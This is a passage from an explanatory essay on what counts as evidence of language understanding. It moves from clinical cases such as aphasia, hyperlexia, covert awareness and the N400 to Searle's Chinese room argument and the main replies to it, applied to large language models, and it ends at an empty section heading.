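The name "isolation of the speech area" suggests that repetition survives because intact speech areas are disconnected from the rest of the brain. Using more recent imaging, *Brain structural and functional correlates of the heterogenous progression of mixed transcortical aphasia* found partial damage to the speech areas and the main pathway between them in every case it examined. So the traditional explanation is at best incomplete, but the patients could still repeat speech much better than they could understand it.

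### Reading aloud

Children with hyperlexia read words aloud much better than they understand language. They usually start reading early, without formal teaching, and have a strong interest in written material. Many are autistic.

Luo and Su (2023), in *Meta-linguistic awareness skills in Chinese-speaking children with hyperlexia*, studied a nine-year-old autistic boy in Hong Kong who had begun to read at five. He named 140 of 150 characters correctly on a test for his school grade, two standard deviations above the average. On a test of sentence comprehension, he scored below the 0.1 percentile, about the level of a five-and-a-half-year-old. The comprehension tests used spoken language, so his difficulty extended beyond print.

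Luo and Su suggest that the boy connected whole characters directly with their sounds. He was worse than other children, including a group about three years younger, at judging whether made-up characters were properly structured, so he does not seem to have worked out each pronunciation from the character's parts. He was much better at reading aloud than at understanding, but his scores still showed a good deal of understanding, including of some of what he heard.

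A person who seems only to turn letters into sounds may understand some of what they read. *Hyperlexia in a 4-year-old boy with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* (Atkin and Lorch, 2006) describes a child with no spontaneous speech and a mental age of about 17 months. He paraphrased some of the texts he read, and sometimes chose the right pronunciation for words whose sound depends on their meaning. Atkin and Lorch took this as evidence of linguistic development far beyond his mental age, and even beyond his actual age.

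Words with one spelling but two pronunciations can help test whether a reader understands a sentence. "Tear" sounds different in "There was a tear in her eye" and "There was a tear in her dress", and a reader who knows only how letters correspond to sounds can't tell which pronunciation to use. *No association between autistic traits and contextual influences on eye-movements during reading* reports that autistic people tend to do relatively badly on such sentences, which many researchers took as a sign that they had trouble understanding whole sentences. However, many autistic participants get nearly everything right. In *Reading for Comprehension in Individuals with Down Syndrome, Autism Spectrum Disorder and Typical Development*, autistic readers produced the less common pronunciation more accurately when earlier words pointed to it, as did typically developing readers.

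The test is better than reading aloud because a correct answer depends on more than spelling, but it still doesn't require full comprehension. Someone who had learned only that "eye" goes with one pronunciation of "tear" and "dress" with the other would get both sentences right without knowing whether anyone was crying.

### Winning at Scrabble

Nigel Richards, a New Zealander, has won world Scrabble titles in two languages he doesn't speak. He spent nine weeks memorising the official French word list before winning the French title in 2015, when he beat a native speaker from Gabon in the final, according to DW's *The French-language Scrabble champion doesn't speak French* (2015). He won it again in 2018. Graham-McLay (2024), in *A New Zealander studied for a year to win the Spanish world Scrabble title*, reports that he then spent a year on the Spanish list and lost one of 24 games at the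 world championships in Granada, while the runner-up, an Argentine who speaks Spanish, won 18.

Richards does not talk to reporters, so the evidence about what he understands comes mostly from his friend Liz Fagerlund, a Scrabble official. ZME Science's *A Scrabble champion won the Spanish world title without speaking a word* reports that she said after his first French title that he wouldn't know what the words meant and probably couldn't hold a conversation in French. Her guess is well informed but probably a little too strong, since he almost certainly recognised French words that are also English, such as "table" and "train".

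Richards's victories are no evidence that he understands French or Spanish, because Scrabble players need to know which strings of letters the rules allow, what the tiles are worth and where to put them, but not what the words mean. In Horst's terms, Richards could treat the words as counters, pieces with a place in a system of rules, and ignore their meaning. He plainly understands a great deal about Scrabble. For almost anyone else, though, recognising tens of thousands of Spanish words would be excellent evidence of knowing Spanish, since hardly anybody learns that many without learning the language.

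### Understanding without visible behaviour

Adrian Owen and colleagues described the opposite situation in *Detecting awareness in the vegetative state* (2006). Five months after a traffic accident left a 23-year-old woman with a severe brain injury, she had a diagnosis of *vegetative state*, in which patients have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of awareness. Owen's team scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They asked her to imagine playing tennis at some times and walking through her home at others. The first request produced activity in an area involved in planning movement, and the second in areas involved in finding one's way around. Healthy volunteers given the same instructions showed the same patterns.

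The researchers concluded that the patient had understood the requests and was aware of herself and her surroundings. The Psychologist reported that the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache warned against generalising from one patient with relatively few lesions. He also asked why, if she was conscious, she made no deliberate movements, given that her pathways for movement were undamaged. The scan could not explain her stillness, which was only an absence of evidence for understanding, but it gave positive evidence that she had understood the instructions.

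Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for the same thing in 353 adults at six centres. Staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale. Within a week of that examination, they gave commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during fMRI or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. Of the 241 patients who had not visibly followed a command or spoken intelligibly, 60 (25%) showed a response in their brain activity. Some of the 241 had shown other signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes. Among the 140 in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20%) responded.

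The method also missed most of the patients who had followed commands or spoken intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 of these 112 patients (38%) responded on fMRI or EEG. The imaging tasks require a patient to remember an instruction and keep following it for minutes, which is harder than squeezing a hand once, and the researchers had set up their analyses to avoid false positives. When the centres tested their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy people, between 70% and 100% responded. A patient who does not respond may therefore still understand.

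A positive result is much more informative than a negative one, because brain activity is unlikely to match a series of instructions for several minutes by chance. But the rate of positive results ranged from 2% to 45% across the centres, which had recruited different patients and used different tasks. In patients tested with both fMRI and EEG, the two methods agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. Bodien and colleagues think that patients' awareness may fluctuate, or that the two methods measure different things. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how common covert understanding is among unresponsive patients in general.

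These patients are a problem for a behaviourist who counts only visible actions. She could say that they are still disposed to act but that an injury prevents the disposition from showing. That may be right, but she needs evidence from inside the head to know which patients have the disposition. A less restrictive version of the ability account can explain these cases more easily, because imagining a game of tennis on request is something a patient does, even if nobody at the bedside can see it.

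### The N400

The tennis test needs a patient who cooperates, but researchers can also look for a response to meaning in people who are only listening. The best-known such response is the N400, a negative change in the voltage at the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it by accident in 1980. *Time is of the Essence* describes their experiment, in which participants read sentences one word at a time. Three quarters of the sentences ended normally, as in "I shaved off my moustache and beard". The others had strange endings, like "He planted string beans in his car", or nonsensical ones, like "I take my coffee with cream and dog". The strange endings produced an N400, and the nonsensical ones produced a larger one.

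Later experiments showed that ordinary words also produce an N400, and that it is smaller when the context makes a word more predictable. A larger response to "dog" than to "sugar" therefore shows that the brain has registered a difference in how well they fit the context. To do this, it must have identified the word and used something it had learned about which words or things go together.

A person's brain might treat a word as a good fit for a sentence even if the person hasn't worked out what the sentence says. In a Dutch experiment that *Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension* cites, people read sentences like "the javelin has the athletes thrown", which has the javelin doing the throwing. The reversal produced a positive brain response called the P600, which comes later than the N400. Researchers disagree about which parts of comprehension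 the two responses reflect, but the brain might treat "thrown" as a good fit here simply because it is related to "javelin" and "athletes".

*Diagnostic Developments in Differentiating Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome and the Minimally Conscious State* describes a 2004 study in which almost 40% of vegetative patients had some N400 response to anomalous sentences, and 12% had waveforms like those of healthy people. In another study, of 92 unresponsive patients, those with an N400 were more likely to recover later, according to *Electrophysiological and Neuroimaging Studies*. The absence of an N400 may be due to aphasia, so it doesn't show that a patient is unaware. An N400 does show that some processing of meaning survives, but such processing can occur unconsciously. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* therefore separates patients whose brains process language without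 evidence of conscious processing from those who follow commands.

### From people to machines

A test of understanding must be one that a person who only processed the words would probably fail. Someone could repeat a sentence, read it aloud or recognise it as Spanish without understanding it. A better test requires the person to do something that depends on how the words combine, in sentences they have not met before. "Put the spoon behind the cup" and "Put the cup behind the spoon" contain the same words, so nobody could work out which object to move from word associations alone. The examiner must also consider other reasons for failure, such as deafness, paralysis or an inability to concentrate, and should offer more than one way to respond.

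Even a good test of whether a person understands words relies on assumptions about people. An examiner who hears sensible answers to a hundred questions about a story can usually assume that the person did not memorise them beforehand, because that would take more effort than reading the story. The unusual case of Richards, who memorised a word list, shows that this kind of assumption can fail. It is much less safe for a language model, which may have trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

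Brain measures are even harder to apply to machines. Owen's team could interpret the patient's scan because healthy volunteers, whose brains were organised in the same way and whose understanding nobody doubted, had done the same tasks. A language model has no area for planning movement, and there is no comparison group of machines that are agreed to understand English.

A researcher could instead look for a machine's counterpart of the N400, and would easily find one in *surprisal*, a measure of how unexpected a word is. *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* gives it as −log P, where P is the word's probability given what came before. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10. Researchers have compared language models' surprisal values with the size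 of people's brain responses. A model will give "dog" a much higher surprisal than "sugar" after "I take my coffee with cream and". But it would do so whether or not it understood the sentence, because it is trained to predict the next word.

Researchers can still check whether a test for machines is too easy. They could train a model on text with scrambled word order, so it could learn which words occur together but not how English combines them. If that model could tell the two instructions about the spoon and the cup apart as reliably as a normally trained one, the test would be too easy. If only the normally trained model passed, researchers could rule out that it relied solely on which words occur together, but it might still be using another shortcut.

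## Why does Searle say that manipulating symbols is not understanding?

The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) argued that correct answers can never show that a computer understands language, even if researchers keep making the test harder to rule out shortcuts. He thought a computer could answer every question as a native speaker would and still not understand a word. In his Chinese room argument, he imagined a person doing all of the computer's work by hand and considered what that person would understand.

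### Forerunners

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces the idea of looking inside a thinking machine back to Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716). He imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception, so Leibniz concluded that no machine perceives. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would also find only cells releasing chemicals at each other. If brains think, then failing to find a thought among a machine's parts proves little about whether the machine thinks.

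Peter Winch made a different point in *The Idea of a Social Science and its Relation to Philosophy* (1958). Someone who understands Chinese, he wrote, "is not a man who has a firm grasp of the statistical probabilities" with which Chinese words occur. This sounds like an objection to language models, which learn such probabilities. Winch was probably right that knowing the probabilities is not the same as understanding, but a system might still come to understand Chinese by learning them, if predicting the next word well enough required working out what the text was about.

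The closest forerunner of Searle's argument is Dneprov's (1961) Soviet short story *The Game*. In it, Professor Zarubin seats 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium, where for hours they receive binary numbers from their neighbours, do a small calculation and pass on the result. The next day he reveals that they were acting as the parts of a computer, and that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, though none of them knows Portuguese.

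A delegate objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts. Zarubin asks whether the air in the stadium was then full of "machine superthoughts", and the delegate sits down. He gave up too soon, because each player handled only a few digits at a time, and their ignorance of the sentence is poor evidence about what all of them could do together. Searle avoided this weakness by giving the whole job to one person. Alan Turing had already described such an arrangement in 1948, when he wrote a chess program as instructions that a person could follow correctly without knowing that the result was a game of chess.

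### The room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) responded to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served a burned one, and leaves angrily without paying. People asked whether he ate it will say no, although this isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle used the name *strong AI* for the view that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand it. He had no objection to *weak AI*, which treats computers only as tools for studying the mind.

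Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. Later he gets a third batch, with more rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. He might not even recognise the writing as Chinese. Eventually he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

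The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and to an outsider his answers in both languages are equally good. But he answers the English questions by understanding the story, about a man and a hamburger, and working out what probably happened, while in Chinese he only matches shapes. Searle concludes that Schank's computer understands nothing either, since it has nothing that he lacks in the room. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and that he understands French better than German, but insists that the computer has no understanding at all. On whether programs explain human understanding, he argues more cautiously that nobody has given any reason to think they do, and doesn't claim to have shown that they don't.

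The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces this argument to two premises. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese. So strong AI is false. This follows as long as the thing that is supposed to understand Chinese is the thing running the program, which here is Searle. Many critics say that the whole system of man, rules and papers understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise all of it and still not understand Chinese.

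Larry Hauser accuses Searle of moving too quickly from seeming to understand nothing to understanding nothing, since people may not always know what they understand. But Searle doesn't have to rely on how things seem to him. Somebody could ask him in English what the last Chinese story was about, or show him a hamburger and ask for the matching symbol, and he would have no idea. Like the reader who can only pronounce English, he can't connect the words with what Ayer called actual situations.

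Some critics distrust the example because a person working by hand would be absurdly slow. Daniel Dennett thinks that speed is essential to intelligence, and Steven Pinker suggests that people stop calling a process understanding once it is slowed down enough. Tim Maudlin denies that slowness rules out thought, and he seems to be right, at least about understanding. If aliens thought a thousand times faster than people do, that would not show that people fail to understand their own languages.

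### The numbered argument

Ten years later Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, put the general argument into numbered steps. It has three premises, which he calls axioms, and a conclusion:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself does not constitute semantics and is not sufficient for it.
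4. So programs do not constitute minds and are not sufficient for them.

To check that the argument is valid, suppose that running a program were enough for having a mind. Anything with a mind has mental contents, so running the program would be enough for those too. But a program is only syntax, so syntax would be enough for semantics, which contradicts the third premise. This reasoning works only if *every* mind has contents, whereas Searle's second premise covers only human minds. He could easily strengthen it, because a mind that never had a thought about anything could hardly understand a language.

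The first premise is true of a program on paper, but nobody thinks that a program on paper understands Chinese. Dennett points out that it can't even add. A program does something only when it runs, and running it is a physical process with causes and effects. David Chalmers makes the point by parodying Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

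Searle could answer that a recipe calls for particular ingredients, such as flour and butter, whereas a program can run on almost anything, including the water pipes and beer cans in his own examples. If a computer understood Chinese because of something special about silicon, the program would not be what made it understand. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the silicon produces the understanding. But all the machines that run a given program also share a pattern of causes, in which each state leads to the next. Functionalists think understanding depends on this causal pattern, which is more than a string of symbols.

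Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Searle treats it as a logical truth and defends it by trying to imagine the opposite. Suppose he reads the symbols in the room as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the shapes or the rules makes the Chinese reading the right one. This is a good reason to think that form alone does not fix meaning. It is a weaker reason to deny meaning to a machine whose states also depend on things outside it, because those connections might favour one reading.

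Paul and Patricia Churchland, whose reply appeared in the same issue of *Scientific American*, argued that Searle assumed what he had to prove. They compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't be electromagnetic. The waves from a hand-waved magnet oscillate far too slowly to be seen. Similarly, meaning might consist of the right kind of syntax, even if nobody can detect any meaning in the room. Searle replied that physicists explained light by its causes, whereas 0s and 1s have no physical powers to discover. They have none in the abstract, but the circuits that carry them do. The Churchlands' comparison shows that the apparent absence of meaning from the room is weak evidence that symbol manipulation can't produce it, but doesn't show that it can.

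William Rapaport rejects the third premise. He thinks that understanding is a special kind of syntax, in which symbols such as Chinese words are linked to concepts that the system also represents syntactically. Other philosophers accept the premise but think that meaning comes from causal connections with the world. On a simple version of their view, a state of a brain or a computer is about kiwis if the presence of kiwis causes it in the right way. Some of them therefore want to put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle answers that the camera's signals would reach him as just more symbols.

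So Searle's argument is strong against anyone who thinks form alone is enough for understanding. But if someone credits a running machine with understanding because of its causes and effects, Searle also has to argue that those causes are the wrong kind.

### What Searle does not claim

Searle accepts that machines can think. He denies only that anything could think or understand solely because it runs the right program. He regards people as machines that think with their brains. He also accepts that people might build an artificial machine that thinks, certainly if they gave it a nervous system enough like a human one, and perhaps out of different materials. He calls it an empirical question whether only biological systems can think. He allows that a digital computer can think, but only in the trivial sense that one can describe a brain as running some program.

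In 1990 he adds a fourth axiom, that brains cause minds, and infers that any other system that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of brains. The other system needn't work the way a brain does. Searle compares it to an electric engine, which must match a gas engine's power to drive a car as fast but may produce that power in a completely different way. He also doesn't know which of the brain's powers produce understanding, so nobody can use the principle to tell whether a particular machine has them.

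Searle often warns against confusing simulation with duplication. A computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and a simulated stomach can't digest a pizza, so he sees no reason to think simulated understanding would be understanding. But a computer that simulates a chess player produces real chess moves, which can beat a human opponent. If understanding is an ability, it may be more like chess than rain. The comparison with rain is more convincing if understanding is an experience, or something else that only certain physical processes can cause.

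### Intrinsic and derived intentionality

According to Searle, the computer lacks intentionality of its own. A mental state has *intrinsic* or original intentionality in its own right, whereas something has *derived* intentionality because people interpret it or use it in a certain way. A cook's belief that the jar contains salt is about salt whether or not anybody interprets it, but the label on the jar is about salt only because people use the word "salt" for that substance.

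Searle thinks that the symbols in a computer, like the words on a label, have meaning only for the people who use them. If someone types "2 plus 2 equals?", the machine prints "4", but only the person takes the figure to stand for a number. People may say that an adding machine knows how to add, or that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle considers these statements metaphors, which come naturally because tools serve human purposes.

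Dennett denies that anything, even a person, has intrinsic intentionality. He thinks we attribute beliefs to people, animals and machines because doing so helps us predict what they will do. Fred Dretske takes an intermediate position. He agrees with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, but he thinks a state can get genuine content from its history, through natural selection or learning. In his view, if lightning struck a swamp and produced an exact copy of a living person, the copy would have no beliefs because it would have no such history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this view seems to allow an artificial system that learns to have states with genuine content.

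Some critics also argue that being about something doesn't depend on interpretation. A photograph of Turing is still a photograph of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes him for somebody else. This is a fair objection to the idea that everything outside a mind gets its intentionality from interpreters. But a photograph doesn't understand anything, so even if a computer's states are about hamburgers without anybody interpreting them, the computer needs something more to understand the word "hamburger". Searle thinks this has to do with consciousness, since he holds that intrinsically intentional states must be at least potentially conscious.

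### Does syntax depend on an observer?

In the Chinese room argument, Searle takes for granted that a computer at least has a syntax. He withdraws that concession in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association. Computation is the manipulation of symbols such as 0 and 1, he argues, but a voltage, cog or water level counts as a symbol only because somebody treats it as one. We might find an object in nature shaped like a chair, but it would not function as a chair until somebody used it as one. Similarly, Searle thinks we can find patterns in the brain but can't discover that it is computing, because people assign computation to physical events. He concludes that the claim that the brain is a digital computer has no clear sense, and so is not even false.

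Searle's best-known example is the wall behind him. He says it contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, an early word processor, so the wall is running WordStar under the usual definition of computation. In a conference paper, Preston separates the argument that everything would count as a computer from the argument that syntax depends on an observer. Searle thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that syntax would still depend on an observer.

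Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland all deny that the wall is running WordStar. If a typist had pressed a different key, a computer running the program would have gone into a different state, and nothing like that is true of the wall. This fact about how the computer works doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Georges Rey adds that a property can be absent from physics without depending on an observer. Physicists have no use for the term "parasite", for example, but tapeworms were parasites before anyone had thought about them. Searle is right that engineers choose which voltage to call 1, but their choice doesn't change what the circuits do. Horst's machine-counters, the patterns that play a causal part in a machine's workings, therefore seem to survive Searle's argument.

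The address also raises a problem for the Chinese room. The man in the room deliberately follows the rules he reads, whereas Searle says in the address that a computer follows no rules and only behaves as if it did. If so, the man is a worse stand-in for a computer than he first appeared. Critics can say that the machine doesn't have to get semantics from syntax, because by Searle's own account it has no syntax of its own. It would have to get semantics from a complex arrangement of causes, and the Chinese room doesn't show that this is impossible.

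### Learned weights instead of written rules

In 2001 Robert Damper dismissed Searle's example because a program that could pass for a Chinese speaker was science fiction. Language models now hold fluent conversations in Chinese, but they work differently from the programs Searle had in mind, which Schank's team wrote by hand. A language model relies on numerical weights set during training, and nobody writes down rules for Chinese.

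Searle had already considered neural networks in 1990. He imagined a "Chinese gym" full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of some part of the network. He argued that a single man could do the whole job, since a computer can carry out any parallel computation one step at a time. A single man could also run a language model by hand. He would look up the list of numbers for each token, multiply and add them according to the table of weights, and use the final numbers to choose the next token. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly that many multiplications for each token. At one per second, nonstop, the man would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single token, and he would learn no Chinese from it.

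The origin of the weights therefore makes no difference to what the man understands. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) draws the same conclusion about the network, since it treats learned weights and written rules as two ways of manipulating symbols. But learning complicates Searle's 1980 account, which placed the source of the intentionality in the minds of the programmers and users. No programmer told a language model what usually happens when a restaurant burns a hamburger. It learned that from the writing of a huge number of people, most of whom didn't know they were contributing. On Dretske's view, this history might help give the model's states content of their own.

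The best recent argument for Searle's side is about consciousness, but it can be adapted to understanding. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) considers a model whose weights no longer change. In principle, a much simpler kind of network could match the model's outputs as closely as one likes, and a lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible input, could match that network. The table is not conscious, so anyone who thinks the model is conscious must point to a difference between them other than their answers. The same reasoning applies to understanding if the table understands nothing. This is a serious problem for anyone who infers understanding from answers alone, but it does not show that language models understand nothing, because a model and a table produce their answers in very different ways.

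The difference also matters in practice, because nobody could build the table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of only ten tokens. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar point against Searle. A Chinese speaker can answer "What is four times thirty-seven?" and any number of similar questions, so a room that passes for a Chinese speaker must do the same. No finite rulebook could list all the answers, so the room's rulebook must contain general procedures that also work for numbers its writers never considered.

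Searle could accept this, since his argument is supposed to cover every possible program, including one with general procedures. But it shows that his talk of matching squiggles with squoggles makes the rules sound much simpler than they would have to be. A man who did Chinese multiplication for long enough might notice the pattern and work out which characters were the numerals. He would have far less chance of working out which characters meant "hamburger", because nothing in the rules would connect them with food. So the objection to Searle is more persuasive for number words, whose meaning depends largely on their relations to each other, than for words that describe things in the world.

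*Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) also relates Searle's problem to language models, but describes it as a lack of grounding, meaning that their knowledge comes from outside and is not built up through experience. This complaint is narrower than Searle's because it concerns how a system got its knowledge, not whether it manipulates symbols. Grounding is also partly a matter of degree. Most people know about Antarctica only from what others have written or filmed, although they can relate it to cold they have felt.

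Many language models now also act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a model and a "harness", a program that controls how the model is called, lets it use tools and keeps track of what has happened. Searle would still deny that the system understands, because he could carry out the harness's instructions by hand as well.

Searle's example shows that if a language model understands Chinese purely because of the computation it carries out, then a man doing the same computation by hand, with a pencil, a table of weights and a huge amount of paper, would form a system that also understands Chinese. This would be true even if the man himself never learned a word of it.

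## Could the whole system understand when its parts do not?

Many functionalists accept that a man, a pencil and a heap of paper could together understand Chinese, an idea Searle finds absurd. If understanding consists in playing a certain causal role, the rules, the stored symbols and the man's notes could together play that role, while the man only carried out the steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey compares him to a computer's central processing unit, the component that executes a program's instructions. Nobody expects a processor to know what its program is for, so a functionalist thinks the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it.

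### From the man to the system

Searle called this objection the systems reply. He argued that if the man memorises the whole system and still doesn't understand Chinese, then neither does the system, because the system "is just a part of him".

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland argues that neither version of Searle's argument works. In the original version, Searle starts from the premise that manipulating symbols does not enable the man to understand Chinese, and concludes that it does not enable the system to understand it. Copeland compares this to arguing that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never done so. He objects only that the conclusion doesn't follow. He doesn't claim that the system understands Chinese, and he thinks that Schank's program understood nothing.

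If the man memorises the rules, the whole system becomes part of him. His failure to understand Chinese then shows that the system doesn't understand it only if we assume that when a person can't do something, no part of him can do it either. Copeland invents a counterexample. Researchers kidnap a man and imprint a program for proving theorems of logic on a small area of his cortex, without harming his other abilities. They wire that area to a keyboard and a screen. The man watches the proofs appear and can't follow them, so a part of him can prove theorems that he can't. Searle could say that the man is proving them without realising it, but then the man who memorised the rulebook might also understand Chinese without realising it.

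Searle also cannot easily say that only whole people understand things, because he has written that his own brain understands English. David Cole reverses the example by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese. The neurons would wrongly doubt that their chemical exchanges produced someone who understood English.

### A second mind in the same head

Cole and Ned Block also doubt that a man who memorised the rules would become the system. They think he would be more like someone with multiple personalities, one speaking only English and the other only Chinese. This is a version of the virtual mind reply, according to which running the program creates a new mind distinct from both the man and the machinery.

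The computer scientist John McCarthy (1989) explained the idea in a draft letter to *Scientific American*. Computers often run one program that carries out the instructions of another, and the man who has memorised the rules does something similar. McCarthy calls the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process he is carrying out Man2, and in his account only Man2 knows Chinese.

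Cole supports the reply by imagining that people outside the room ask in Chinese about the speaker's height, breakfast and opinion of Mao. The answers do not describe Searle or express his opinions. The same program might also answer questions in Korean, expressing different memories and opinions and denying that it knew any Chinese. There would then seem to be two speakers, neither of whom was Searle.

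This is a good reason to think that Searle isn't the one who understands the Chinese questions, if anyone does, but a much weaker reason to think that anyone does. A novelist can give two characters different memories and opinions without creating two minds. The comparison is imperfect because the novelist understands what her characters say, whereas Searle doesn't understand the Chinese answers. But language models can also answer as many different characters, and a consistent life story doesn't show that the person it describes exists.

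Searle had already considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems. He says the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. That is true of what the man consciously knows, but the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem knows anything more. Roger Penrose objects to the virtual mind on different grounds. He imagines the people of India doing the processing together, and finds it implausible that this would produce a disembodied understanding that had no effect on anybody's consciousness. But Cole's neurons don't notice Cole, and the people doing the processing would likewise have no reason to notice such a mind.

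Searle's best argument against the systems reply is that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between is enough for understanding, then the stomach understands too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. Functionalists can answer that a stomach has the wrong organisation, but then they have to explain which organisation is right.

### Copying the brain

A program could be organised like a brain that already understands Chinese. In the brain simulator reply, the program reproduces the firing of every neuron in a native speaker's brain while the speaker follows a story. Defenders of the reply say that if the speaker understands the story, the program must understand it too.

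Searle finds this an odd reply from believers in strong AI, who were supposed to think that psychologists could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then imagines the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until Chinese answers come out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and that the man could instead carry out all the neuron firings in his imagination. In his view, the simulation copies only the formal pattern of the firings and leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states.

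This argument is weaker than the original one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Searle now relies on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. He no longer relies on his own failure to understand Chinese, because nobody would expect the man at the valves to understand it.

His Chinese gym, in which many men do the work of a neural network, has the same weakness. Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, reply that no neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with more than 10<sup>3</sup> connections on average, so they calculate that a gym with one person for each connection would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. They would presume that such a gym, if built faithfully, could think, though they admit that their theory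 of how brains work may be wrong.

Copeland uses Searle's own warnings about simulation against him. Searle insists that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, so a simulation can lack something the original has. The network that the men in the gym are simulating might therefore understand Chinese even if the men as a group don't. This objection supports the case for understanding in brains, and in machines built like them, more than in language models. A language model already runs as arithmetic on ordinary chips, so a man who does the same arithmetic is running the model rather than simulating it.

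Other philosophers imagine replacing a brain bit by bit. Zenon Pylyshyn supposed that chips gradually replaced your brain cells, each with exactly the same inputs and outputs as the original cell. He wrote that you would probably go on speaking just as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient called Otto, whose neurons fail one by one. Surgeons give him artificial neurons, which Searle operates by radio from the Chinese room without knowing what they are for. Otto's remaining neurons fire as they always did, so he talks as sensibly as before and still says he understands people.

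If Otto stops understanding, either he stops at one particular neuron, which seems arbitrary, or his understanding fades while he goes on insisting that nothing has changed. Functionalists conclude that he never stops. They are right if understanding is an ability, because Otto can still do everything he could before. But they may be wrong if it is an experience, because he would say the same things whether or not the experience had faded.

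Searle might answer that a chip could match a neuron's inputs and outputs without having the causal powers that he thinks any artificial mind would need. Churchland and Churchland object that nobody knows which powers are relevant. Brains can rot and harbour viruses, for example, but an artificial mind presumably needn't do either. The Churchlands describe an artificial retina and cochlea that Carver Mead and his colleagues built from chips, without any neurochemicals. Their output closely resembled that of the real organs.

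Searle could reply that producing the right output isn't the same as seeing or hearing, and Churchland and Churchland agree that the artificial retina sees nothing. But if the missing power didn't affect when any neuron fired, it wouldn't affect anything Otto said or did, so no conversation with him could reveal that it was missing. Even if the replacement argument succeeds, it shows only that chips organised like a brain could understand, and nobody has built a language model by copying a brain neuron by neuron.

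### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese. They think it is the wrong kind of machine, because a brain passes patterns of activity through a vast number of connections at once instead of applying rules to symbols one at a time. But they deny that Searle knows his third premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. They say that it already carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion, and they set out their comparison with light as a parallel argument:

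1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves do not constitute luminance and are not sufficient for it.
4. So electricity and magnetism do not constitute light and are not sufficient for it.

James Clerk Maxwell suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have defended the third premise by waving a magnet by hand in a dark room and pointing out that no light was visible. Maxwell could have correctly answered that the room was full of light too faint to see, but people would probably have laughed at him.

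Searle replies that 0s and 1s have no physical powers, but the computers that carry them do. He sees no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but then the hardware would be responsible, and believers in strong AI say that the hardware doesn't matter. Functionalists think understanding depends on a causal pattern that different machines can share, rather than on the abstract symbols or the hardware.

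Physicists accepted Maxwell's idea, however, because electromagnetic waves turned out to behave like light and travel at the same speed. Nobody has yet explained in comparable detail how a pattern of causes produces meaning.

### More than 6,000 years per token

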